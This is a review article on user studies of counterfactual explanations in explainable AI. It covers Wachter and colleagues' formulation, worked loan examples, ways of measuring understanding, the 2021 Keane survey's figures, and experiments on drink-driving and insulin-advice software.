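# User studies of counterfactual explanations: whether they improve understanding, and how presentation and effort change the result

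## What a counterfactual explanation is and how understanding is measured

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input of an automated system that would have changed its output. For example, if a bank's software refuses a loan, the explanation might tell the applicant how much higher her income would have had to be for the software to approve it. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by them. They are appealing partly because they mention only the input facts and the decision, whereas a modern model may contain millions of interconnected variables that are extremely hard to explain to a layperson. Psychologists also had reasons to expect that people would respond well to them. Only experiments on people can show whether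 reading a counterfactual explanation improves their understanding of a system.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the standard formulation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, written with the European Union's data protection law in mind. They wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better one. In their example, an applicant is told that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. This literature calls the first part a causal explanation, meaning a statement of the input fact that led to the decision. Many of the experiments give the causal explanation and the counterfactual to different people.

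### The nearest case with a different answer

Each item of input is a feature. A feature is categorical if it takes a few named values, such as employed or unemployed, and continuous if it is a number on a scale, such as income. Write $x$ for an applicant's features, $f(x)$ for the score the model gives them, and $y'$ for the score that would have brought the desired decision. Wachter and colleagues look for the $x'$ that solves

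$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score. The second is the distance between the real applicant and the imagined one. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and in practice the software solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance they suggest

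$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This measure adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the feature's values in the data from their median. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot.

For example, suppose a lender approves an application if 2 × income − loan is at least 60, with all figures in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 who asks for a loan of 10 scores 50 and is refused. If we leave out the MAD weights for now and measure distance as the plain sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 35 with the same loan, a change of 5. This is because each extra thousand of income adds two points to the score, while each thousand off the loan adds only one. Reducing only the loan would take a change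 of 10, and a mixture such as income 33 and loan 6 would take 7. The formula gets closer to the nearest counterfactual as $\lambda$ increases, giving an income of 34.875 with $\lambda=1$ and about 34.99 with $\lambda=10$.

If the formula squared the changes before adding them, instead of using a plain sum, the nearest counterfactual would be income 34 and loan 8, a small adjustment to both features. Wachter and colleagues prefer the plain sum because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which they think makes the result much easier to communicate and understand. They may well be right, but they demonstrated the formula on two data sets, one of law students' grades and one of diabetes risk, and did not test whether readers found the results easier to understand.

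The weights also affect which counterfactual is nearest. Suppose the MAD is 4 for incomes among this lender's applicants and 10 for loans. Raising income by 5 now adds 1.25 to the distance, while cutting the loan by 10 adds exactly 1, so the nearest counterfactual becomes income 30, loan 0. This is correctly calculated but useless to the applicant, because it amounts to advice not to borrow. Wachter and colleagues warn that $x'$ must be a possible case as well as a close one. Their method also treats features as independent. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) point out that a medical system might therefore suggest that a patient gain weight and lower her body-mass index, which she cannot do.

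So even a two-feature rule has many possible counterfactuals. Every point on the line 2 × income − loan = 60 would reverse the refusal, and someone has to choose among them. Choosing an income of 35 and a loan of 10 gives a point counterfactual, which has one exact value for each feature. Other methods give a range.

### The same refusal explained three ways

The lender could give a counterfactual explanation, "If your income had been 35, we would have approved the loan," or a causal one, "We refused the loan because your income was 30." The third common type is feature importance, which scores how much each feature contributed to the output. One way to get such scores is to compare this applicant with an average one, who in this example earns 40, asks for 20 and scores 60. Compared with the average applicant, her lower income reduced her score by 20 points and her smaller loan request raised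 it by 10.

These explanations differ in content as well as in style. The causal explanation tells the reader which feature counted against her, but not how far she fell short. The counterfactual gives one point on the boundary between refusal and approval, but doesn't mention the loan. The feature-importance scores show that the loan helped, but the reader would have to work out what income would have been enough. None of the three includes the rule itself, so a participant has to guess the rest after seeing a single explanation, but may start to piece the rule together after seeing forty.

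### What to ask the participant

Researchers distinguish objective understanding, measured by questions about the system that have right answers, from subjective understanding, which is how well people say they understand it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found half a dozen ways to measure objective understanding. The choice of measure can affect a study's result, because some questions suit some explanations better than others.

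In a common test, participants study a set of explained decisions, then predict new ones without explanations. For example, they might have to predict whether the lender will approve an applicant with an income of 36 and a loan of 20. The score is 52, so the lender refuses. Participants who concluded from the counterfactual that 35 is the income threshold will answer "approve", which reveals their misunderstanding. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used this kind of test with a simulated app that judges whether drinkers are over the legal limit to drive. Participants went through 40 cases with feedback, then predicted the app's answers on 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

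High accuracy on such a test is good evidence that people learned something that carries over to new cases, but it doesn't show what they learned. Guessing between two possible answers gets about half of them right, and common sense about lending or drinking will often do better. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) chose cases on which the model was wrong as often as right, so that knowing the true answer did not help participants predict the model's answer. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because people may have understood an explanation and then forgotten it. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples and could not look back at them, and some reported that they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

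If the explanation stays on screen, participants don't have to remember it, but it may contain the answer to the test question. For example, participants who can still see the original applicant's counterfactual can read off what the lender would have decided if her income had been 37 and her loan the same, but not what it would have decided for an income of 35 and a loan of 12, which scores 58. Alongside their memory test, Hase and Bansal ran a test with the explanation in view. Participants saw a case, the model's decision and an explanation, and predicted the decision on an altered version of the case. *I-CEE* (2023), a study of explanations for image classifiers, showed participants a photograph of a bird beside a selection of explained examples and asked which species the model would choose. Good scores on these tests mean that people can use an explanation while it is in front of them.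 That is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show that they have learned how the system works.

(The altered-case test goes by the name "counterfactual simulation", which causes confusion, because participants in it may be reading any type of explanation at all. The counterfactual is the altered case. The test is still current: *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used it to see whether language models' explanations of their own answers improve people's predictions.)

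Another approach is to ask participants which change would reverse a decision. For example, an applicant with an income of 32 and a loan of 12 is refused, and participants choose the change that would lead to approval: 3 more income, 6 less loan, or 2 more income together with 4 less loan. Only the last reaches 60. To answer reliably, participants need some sense of how income trades off against the loan. This is also the knowledge closest to recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a better decision next time. But counterfactual explanations provide exactly this kind of information, so the question favors them. A right answer also doesn't prove that the participant knows why the system decided as it did. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old who is refused a loan by a bank's model, mainly because of his age. He is told that he would have got the loan with less debt and a higher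 income. This is true, and he could act on it and pass a test on it, but he still wouldn't know the main reason for the refusal.

Experimenters can also ask which features matter. Suppose the lender's form has a box for age, which the rule ignores. Participants could be asked which of income, loan and age the lender uses, or whether a larger loan makes approval more or less likely. These questions are easy for someone who has just read a list of importance scores. A participant who has read only "if your income had been 35" might reasonably conclude that the lender ignores both loan and age, and would be wrong about the loan. Wachter and colleagues warn against the same inference about race, because a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part in the decision. Someone who correctly names income and loan may still not know where the line between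 approval and refusal is.

Finally, researchers can ask people to rate their own understanding, for instance by how far they agree with "I understand how the lender decides" on a scale from 1 to 7. This is easy to do, but it measures how people feel about the explanation and is a poor substitute for the other tests. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) treats a gap between self-rated and tested understanding as expected, since people have misconceptions and do not know what they are missing. Hase and Bansal had participants rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's decision, and compared the ratings with accuracy. On tabular data, a rise from 4 to 5 on their seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between 2.6 percentage points down and 5.3 up, so they could not tell whether the ratings were informative. Rong and colleagues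 describe an experiment by Chromik and others in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. Satisfaction ratings overlap with ratings of understanding. The first item on the satisfaction scale that Warren and colleagues used is "From the explanation, I understand how the app works."

Reliance, or how often a person follows the system's advice, is different from understanding. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation has a reliance of 100 percent but may not understand the system at all. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, divides failures of reliance into following the system when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right.

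Most of these tests simulate a situation that experimenters cannot easily stage, in which real money is at stake and the refusal is real. Rong and colleagues cite *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) as a warning that people may prefer a different explanation in the real task than in a simulated one.

### Compared with what

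To show whether counterfactuals help at all, a study has to compare people who read them with a no-explanation control, a group that sees the same applicants and decisions without any explanations. If people who read counterfactuals predict the lender's decisions correctly 70 percent of the time, the control group might do just as well, having worked out from the cases alone that applicants with high incomes and small loans tend to be approved. Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no earlier evaluation of this kind had included such a control. Rong and colleagues add that if a study only compares types of explanation with each other, one type will always score highest, even when none is better than no explanation.

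Researchers include a group that sees causal explanations or feature importance to test whether counterfactuals help more than these alternatives. If the control group scores 60 percent and the causal and counterfactual groups both score 70, then explaining decisions helps, but counterfactual explanations help no more than causal ones, at least for this purpose.

The explanations given to different groups need careful wording. In Warren and colleagues' study, the counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4, the causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. The counterfactual and causal versions match about as closely as English allows, but the counterfactual still contains an extra number, so any advantage it shows may come from the "3" and not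 from the "if". Some researchers also give one group random explanations, to check whether any text that looks like an explanation would have the same effect.

### Designs, effect sizes and null results

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one type of explanation, and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, every participant sees all the types. Rong and colleagues count slightly over 55 percent of their studies as between-subjects, around 30 percent as within-subjects and about 15 percent as a mixture. Comparing people with themselves removes the large differences between quick and slow learners, so within-subjects studies need fewer participants. But participants keep what they have learned, so someone who works out the lender's rule from causal explanations in the first half will do very well in the second half, whatever explanations come with it.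 Varying the order helps to spread this advantage evenly across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

Hase and Bansal's memory test has a milder version of the problem. Participants studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to the explanations alone. Seeing the examples a second time might also have helped a little, and no group saw them again without explanations.

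An effect size expresses how big a difference is. The most common one in these studies is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Warren and colleagues' study, the counterfactual group got 63.6 percent of predictions right and the control group 59.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each. That gives a *d* of a little under 0.6, but the paper reports 0.22. It is safer to rely on the averages, which differ by about four right answers in 80. That difference can count as a medium effect only because the participants' scores varied so little.

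Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its *p*-value is below .05. The *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none. It does not measure the size of the difference, and a value above .05 does not show that the difference is zero. In the same experiment, the causal group got 61.4 percent right, 2.2 points less than the counterfactual group, and this difference was not significant (*p* = .245). The printed averages and standard deviations give a rough 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that the data leave reasonably open, from 1.5 points in favour of causal explanations to 6 points in favour of counterfactuals. The upper end is larger than the advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation. The experiment is therefore compatible with the two types being equally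 good or with counterfactuals being a good deal better.

Small studies are even less conclusive. One of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested leads the reader step by step from a case to a similar one on the other side of the decision boundary, so it is in effect a counterfactual explanation. On tabular data it raised accuracy by 5.3 points, with an interval from about 5 points worse to 15 better. Because the uncertainty is so large, Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat their results with caution. To argue that two explanations are equally good, a researcher would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. Warren and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 126 participants for a 90 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small advantage of counterfactuals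 over causal explanations.

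## Why people were expected to understand counterfactuals, and how few methods were tested

Wachter and colleagues thought that short counterfactuals would be easy to understand. Other researchers agreed, largely for reasons drawn from psychology and philosophy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. He was writing for computer scientists, and complained that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, suggest that Miller's review may have convinced the field that counterfactuals were important.

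### The argument from psychology

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well.

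Knowing the foil also makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. "It has six legs" is enough to explain why the program called something a beetle rather than a spider. It doesn't explain why the program chose beetle rather than bee, since bees also have six legs. A full explanation of "beetle" would have to cover eyes, wings and stingers too. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller says such contrastive explanations are generally easier to give, because the explainer only needs to find a difference between two cases. When a lender refuses a loan, the foil is presumably approval, and a counterfactual explanation describes one difference between this applicant and someone the lender would have approved.

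People also seem to imagine alternatives when they work out causes. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and others showed people two balls colliding, after which one ball went through a gate or missed it. An eye tracker showed that participants looked along the path the ball would have taken without the collision. This fits the old philosophical idea that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If people already use counterfactuals to find causes, counterfactual explanations should suit them.

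Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who studies how people reason about what might have been, gave the reason to expect more from counterfactuals than from causal explanations. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applied this research to AI. According to Byrne, a person who understands a counterfactual keeps both the real case and the imagined one in mind. Suppose the lender from the previous section, which approves an application if 2 × income − loan is at least 60, tells an applicant, "If your income had been 35, we would have approved the loan." She thinks of being approved with an income of 35 and of being refused with her actual income of 30. "We refused the loan because your income was 30" brings only the real case to mind. From the counterfactual, she can see that changing her income would have changed the decision, but she would have to infer this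 from the causal explanation.

### Where the argument is weak

Most of this evidence concerns counterfactuals that people make up themselves about everyday events. Someone who misses a train and thinks "if only I had left ten minutes earlier" has chosen the change herself, and she knows enough about trains to work out what would have followed. An algorithm chose the loan applicant's "35", and it concerns a model she has never seen, so she can't do the same. People may be very good at inventing counterfactuals about their own lives and still learn little from the ones a computer gives them. Miller limits his review to everyday explanations, and Byrne warns that some counterfactuals help comprehension more than others.

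Miller also distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual in a counterfactual explanation. The foil is another outcome (approval), while the counterfactual changes a cause (a higher income). A causal explanation can answer a contrastive question. In Miller's sample dialogue, a person asks why the program called something a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that it did so because the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. His findings are therefore a reason to tell applicants what separates refusal from approval, but not a reason to phrase the explanation with "if" rather than "because". The argument for "if" has to rely on Byrne's claim about the two cases.

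A counterfactual explanation can also assume the wrong foil, the case the user is comparing with. Suppose an applicant with an income of 36 asks for a loan of 20, scores 52 and is refused. The nearest counterfactual, measured by the plain sum of changes, is an income of 40. But she may want to know why the lender refused her and approved her colleague, who also earns 36 but asked for only 12. It is true that she would have been approved with an income of 40, but that doesn't tell her that the difference between the two applications was the loan size. Miller lists comparisons between two people, and between the same person at two times, as distinct kinds of contrastive question. He thinks software will sometimes have to ask users for the foil or infer it, which may be difficult.

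Miller writes that people seem "cognitively wired" for contrastive explanations, and that one can therefore argue that laypeople will find them more intuitive. He thinks this holds even though AI models involve shorter chains of causes than the real world does, which might let people cope with complete explanations. The hypothesis is reasonable. He also cites studies by Lim and Dey in which users of context-aware applications often asked "Why not ...?", which shows that people want contrastive answers. Neither the argument nor the studies show that people predict a system's decisions better after reading a contrastive explanation.

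Keeping two cases in mind also takes more effort than keeping one. The applicant who reads about an income of 35 has to remember two incomes and two decisions, and a counterfactual that changed her loan as well would add two more numbers. Keane and colleagues report that in some experiments counterfactuals took more mental effort than other explanations and did not always do better. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, although six of them called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. The second case may not be the cause, since the two kinds of explanation also differ in other ways. Still, the extra case could hurt as well as help, and we can't tell from psychology alone which effect is larger.

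### What the 2021 survey counted

Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations and found that most of the papers proposing them reported no test on people. Nearly every statistic that later papers quote on such testing comes from this survey, but those papers often report its findings differently, partly because it contains several different counts.

| What the authors of the paper did | Count | Share |
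|---|---|---|
| Ran any user study of counterfactual explanations | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| Ran a user study of the method they proposed | 25 papers | 21% of all 117 papers, or 25% of the 100 that propose a method |
| Compared their method with another in a user study | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |

The 31 percent includes experiments that test counterfactuals in general, without using any particular algorithm. A researcher might write the explanations by hand and compare people who read them with a control group who got no explanation. The claim that about one in three papers on counterfactual explanations includes a user study is based on this figure.

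The survey's abstract gives 21 percent as the share of the 100 methods that had been tested on users, but the body of the survey counts 25 such papers out of 100. The 21 percent probably comes from dividing 25 by the total number of papers, 117, which gives 21.4 percent. The correct figure for methods would then be 25 percent. This makes little difference to the argument, since three quarters of the methods still had no user test.

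The 7 percent includes only papers that compared one method with another in user studies. Keane and colleagues also describe them more loosely as papers whose user studies address the detailed properties of their methods. An experiment might show that one algorithm's counterfactuals are better than no explanation without showing that the algorithm is preferable to the other 99.

Several later papers mix these figures up. Warren and colleagues wrote that just 21 percent of 117 papers included any user testing, but the correct figure is 31 percent. Keane co-wrote that paper, so the mistake is easy to make. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) gives 7 percent as the share of methods directly tested on users, which understates the amount of testing by a factor of at least three. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) has the right percentages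 but takes the 31 percent from 127 papers instead of 117. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) repeats the abstract's 21 percent of 100, and correctly explains the 7 percent as comparisons between algorithms. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), reports the figures most carefully, with 21 percent for tests of specific methods and 7 percent for comparisons.

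Keane and colleagues also criticized the quality of the existing user studies. They write that many had too few participants, used poor or inappropriate statistics, or had designs that nobody could reproduce. They don't say how many studies had each fault, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. They report that most of the studies found counterfactuals useful, usually compared with no explanation, and that participants sometimes preferred them. If the criticisms of method are right, these positive results deserve less confidence than their number suggests. The survey also found that the share of papers with user studies was falling, because researchers were publishing new methods faster than anyone was testing them.

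### Four further deficits

The survey lists five deficits, starting with the neglect of users. The other four concern plausibility, sparsity, coverage and comparative testing, and most of these also involve the lack of user studies.

Every method is supposed to produce plausible counterfactuals, but researchers define and measure plausibility in different ways. Many use distance, assuming that a closer case makes a better explanation. Keane and colleagues point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with 2 rooms but makes no sense. They also show two counterfactuals for a recording of electrical activity in the brain. One is a real recording from the data, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other is synthetic and at a distance of only 3.88, but it contains a spike that makes it unlike the recordings in the data. By this measure, the synthetic one is about ten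 times better. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either of them plausible. They knew of no user study showing which distance formula, if any, matched people's own sense of closeness.

Researchers have since begun to fill this gap, and the results are not encouraging for the formulas. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 online workers preferred the counterfactual ranked best by a distance measure in about 64 percent of cases, and the one that changed the fewest features in about 70 percent. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard measures with people's ratings on three data sets. The correlations were generally weak and varied a lot between data sets. These studies recorded people's preferences and ratings, so a measure that does poorly here might still predict how much people learn from an explanation, though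 that can't be assumed.

Holding two cases in mind takes effort, which gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' preference for sparse counterfactuals, those that change few features. But Keane and colleagues found no agreement on how few the changes should be. Some researchers aimed for one or two, while others allowed between 8 and 30. The only direct tests came from a group at the University of Ulm, whose participants liked counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. This result counts against the view that fewer changes are always better. It also limits what we can learn from the early positive experiments, because their counterfactuals changed only one feature each.

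Coverage is the share of cases for which a method gives a good explanation. A method might work well on the examples in a paper but produce nonsense for a third of a bank's customers. Only 22 percent of the method papers reported any measure of coverage, and they defined it in different ways. Laugel and others, cited in the survey, found that for some methods up to 36 percent of the counterfactuals fell outside the range of the real data. To calculate coverage, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which explanations are good. Keane and Smyth had earlier counted any counterfactual with at most two changes as good. The survey acknowledges that a better rule would need psychological evidence.

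Researchers compared methods more often when the comparison needed no participants. Forty of the 100 method papers reported a comparison, mostly by computer, and some of these compared an algorithm only with variants of itself. Keane and colleagues propose that researchers report a standard set of computed measures, including distance, sparsity and coverage, while user studies establish which of them matter to people. This would at least make methods comparable, but it could also encourage researchers to optimize the wrong things if the measures have little to do with what users need.

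### Reviews since then

Explainable AI as a whole has the same problem, although estimates of its size vary widely. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) collects several from earlier reviews. In one review, 5 percent of papers contained an empirical evaluation. In another, 59 percent had only an informal user study and 9 percent had a thorough evaluation with well-defined measures. In a third review, 22 percent had user studies with human subjects.

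The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of these had terms suggesting that people took part in the evaluation, and 128 (0.7 percent) reported a human study. This probably exaggerates the shortage. Keane and colleagues had already found 36 papers with user studies on counterfactuals alone by 2021, so 128 for every kind of explanation looks too low. The search would have missed any paper that described its participants in other words. The 18,254 papers must also include many that proposed no explanation method and had nothing to test. The 0.7 percent is therefore not evidence that testing has become rarer since Keane and colleagues found 31 percent in a much narrower literature.

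Rong and colleagues reviewed only papers that used an explainable model or technique and tested it on people. They searched five years of leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. The first version of their review covers 85 papers, and a later version 97. The review shows what researchers measure when they run a test, but it can't show how much work goes untested. The first version lists 20 of the 85 papers as measuring objective understanding, 17 as measuring subjective understanding, and 7 as measuring both. Most of the studies therefore did not ask participants questions about the system that had right answers.

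Rong and colleagues also mapped the works that these papers cite, and found almost nothing from psychology or cognitive science. Much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations comes from psychology, so one might have hoped that it would shape the experiments too. Self-report is still popular in newer work. The measures of understanding listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) include statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable". One study on the list went further and compared how important features were in the model with how important participants thought they were.

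A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, would be more useful than another count of papers, but none appears to exist for counterfactual explanations. Nobody appears to have recounted the counterfactual literature since 2021 either, which is presumably why papers from 2024 and 2025 still quote the old percentages. Combining the experiments would be difficult. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Rong and colleagues found that user studies often disagree about understanding and trust, and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers run them.

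*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) briefly lists studies for and against the belief that point counterfactuals improve understanding, which it describes as widespread. It finds that subjective measures consistently support this belief. On objective measures, it lists some experiments that found an improvement and three that it says failed to confirm one. But in one of those three, the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, counterfactuals did better than no explanation, though not clearly better than causal explanations.

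## Experiments in which people predict decisions from tables of facts

Like several other studies, the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues has people go through explained decisions and then predict new ones without help. Each case is a small table of facts about a person or a situation. In most of these studies, the "AI system" is a formula or a short list of rules that the researchers chose, so they can be sure their explanations are true of the system, which they couldn't assume with a large model. This choice also means that the experiments test the idea of a counterfactual explanation rather than any of the hundred or so methods that produce them.

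### The drink-driving app

The app, SafeLimit, estimated blood alcohol with the Widmark equation, a common method, using five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online, with 41 in the counterfactual group, 43 in the causal group and 43 in the control group. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app on two eight-statement questionnaires, each scored from 8 to 40.

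| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

For accuracy, only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups is significant. The percentages pool the 40 cases with feedback and the 40 without. During the first 40, participants answered each case before they saw its explanation, so only the explanations of earlier cases could help them. If counterfactuals teach people how the app works, we would expect the groups to start with similar accuracy and then diverge. But the gap did not differ detectably between the two halves (*p* = .47), and Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals raised accuracy in both halves but did not increase how much people improved from the first to the second. Participants may have learned all they could from the first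 few counterfactuals, or the groups may have differed slightly from the start. The data are public, so someone could check by plotting accuracy case by case.

Some of the gap could also come from explanations making people more willing to guess. At least in the first half, participants could answer "Don't know", which counted as wrong, whereas a guess would be right about half the time. But guessing would account for the whole 4.6-point gap only if the control group answered "Don't know" in about nine more cases per hundred than the group given explanations.

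The groups differed more in their ratings than in their accuracy. The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while the difference in accuracy was about a quarter. The counterfactual group also trusted the app more. Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation, and worry that people might trust a system because its explanations feel good, without learning much from them.

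However, neither explanation group differed significantly from the control group on either scale, even though the control group had read only statements such as "John is over the limit". The causal group gave the lowest ratings. This may be less because people like counterfactuals than because it doesn't help to read that Sarah is over the limit "because she drank 4 units" when the table already shows 4 units. Warren and colleagues suggest a similar reason, and note that the earlier studies in which causal explanations did well had given people general rules, not remarks about a single case.

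*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* later summarized this experiment as showing that counterfactuals improve understanding compared with both causal explanations and no explanation. The original paper does not support the claim about causal explanations.

### Categorical and continuous features

Most methods for producing counterfactuals convert categorical features into numbers so that the same calculation works for them and for continuous features. Warren and colleagues suspected that people treat the two differently. Older psychological research had found that when people imagine how an accident might not have happened, they rarely change a continuous quantity such as speed.

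Each of the 80 cases concerned one feature, with 16 cases per feature. In the second half, participants saw a prompt naming the feature to consider. They did better on the categorical features (gender and stomach fullness) than on the continuous ones (units, weight and duration). They also improved between the two halves on gender (by half a standard deviation) and stomach fullness (by 0.39), but not significantly on the continuous features, so they apparently learned very little about weight or drinking time from 40 cases with feedback.

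Warren and colleagues claim in their abstract that users understand explanations about categorical features more readily. The data don't fully support this, because the advantage for categorical features did not detectably depend on which explanation people read, and the control group read none. Participants seem to have learned about the categorical features from the cases themselves, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion.

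They also suggest that the number of different values a feature takes may matter more than its type. In the materials, duration took 60 values and weight took 36, while gender and stomach fullness took two each. Units of alcohol counts as a continuous feature but took only four values, and people predicted better from it than from weight or duration.

The pattern may simply result from how the researchers selected the cases. To find a case about gender, they took a person from their data, switched the gender, and kept the case if the decision flipped. The equation gives a woman a higher reading than a man of the same weight who drank the same amount. Switching gender could therefore only lower a woman's reading or raise a man's, so every woman in the gender cases was originally over the limit and every man was under it. By the same reasoning, everyone with an empty stomach in the stomach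 cases was over the limit, and everyone with a full one was under it. A participant who noticed this could have answered all these questions correctly without knowing anything else about the app. This shortcut wouldn't work for weight, because someone who weighs 75 kg may be over or under the limit depending on how much he drank. Overall accuracy was too low for many people to have used the shortcut consistently, but occasional use would be enough to produce the pattern.

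Warren, Byrne and Keane published a fuller version in 2023, *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*, with a second study of just over 200 people. They turned continuous features into categories, and people were more accurate on these than on the continuous originals. The second study also replicated the main results of the first. This strengthens the case that people learn more easily from features with a few values than from those with many, though the worry about the shortcut remains if the new cases also contained one.

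Warren and colleagues recommend that methods for recourse favor categorical features when the choice makes no difference to the decision. This seems premature, and it could work against applicants, who can't change many categorical features, such as gender, to get a loan.

### Advice on insulin doses

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked healthy volunteers to imagine they had type 1 diabetes and used software that recommended a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. Each table listed three facts, such as the temperature, the hours slept or the exercise planned. The software followed simple rules, such as recommending a lower dose to anyone who planned more than 17 minutes of exercise.

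One group read rules that explained the reason for the advice and then gave a value, such as a temperature, at which the advice would have been different. Each rule therefore combined a causal explanation with a counterfactual. Another group read about two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which different advice had proved right. The control group read only the advice.

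The first experiment had 45 participants, who saw 18 situations with advice and then 30 new ones. For each new situation, they predicted the advice and named the fact that determined it. The control group named the right fact nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Explanations that gave rules clearly raised this rate, but explanations that gave examples did not. Neither type significantly improved the predictions of the advice (*p* = .264).

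It is odd that people who were better at naming the deciding fact were not clearly better at predicting the advice. Every fact in this system pushed the dose in one direction only, so someone who knows that exercise was decisive should also know that the advice is a lower dose. Van der Waa and colleagues think the situations may have been too intuitive, so that common sense was enough. Several participants also told them that they found it hard to carry the explanations over to new situations. But the experiment was also very small. With 15 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about a whole standard deviation, roughly twice the gap between the counterfactual and control groups in the drink-driving study. (The paper also contains a misprint here. The test statistic for the predictions, *F* = 14.816, is a copy of the one for naming the deciding fact, and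 a *p*-value of .264 would go with an *F* of about 1.4.)

People who read the rules also rated their own understanding higher than the control group did. Across all participants, these ratings were unrelated to how well people predicted the advice (*r* = −.007).

In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the software used slightly wrong thresholds, so a third of its advice was wrong. Participants learned this from feedback on 18 situations, then chose the dose themselves in 30 more while seeing the advice and any explanation. Both explanation groups followed the advice more often than the control group, but neither chose the correct dose significantly more often (*p* = .192). They probably followed more of the bad advice too, because their accuracy would have risen as much as their reliance if they had followed only the good advice more often. The evidence that explanations increased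 reliance is strong for examples (*p* < .001) but weak for rules (*p* = .049). Van der Waa and colleagues report that the result for rules depended on excluding one participant from that group, who followed the advice a third of the time.

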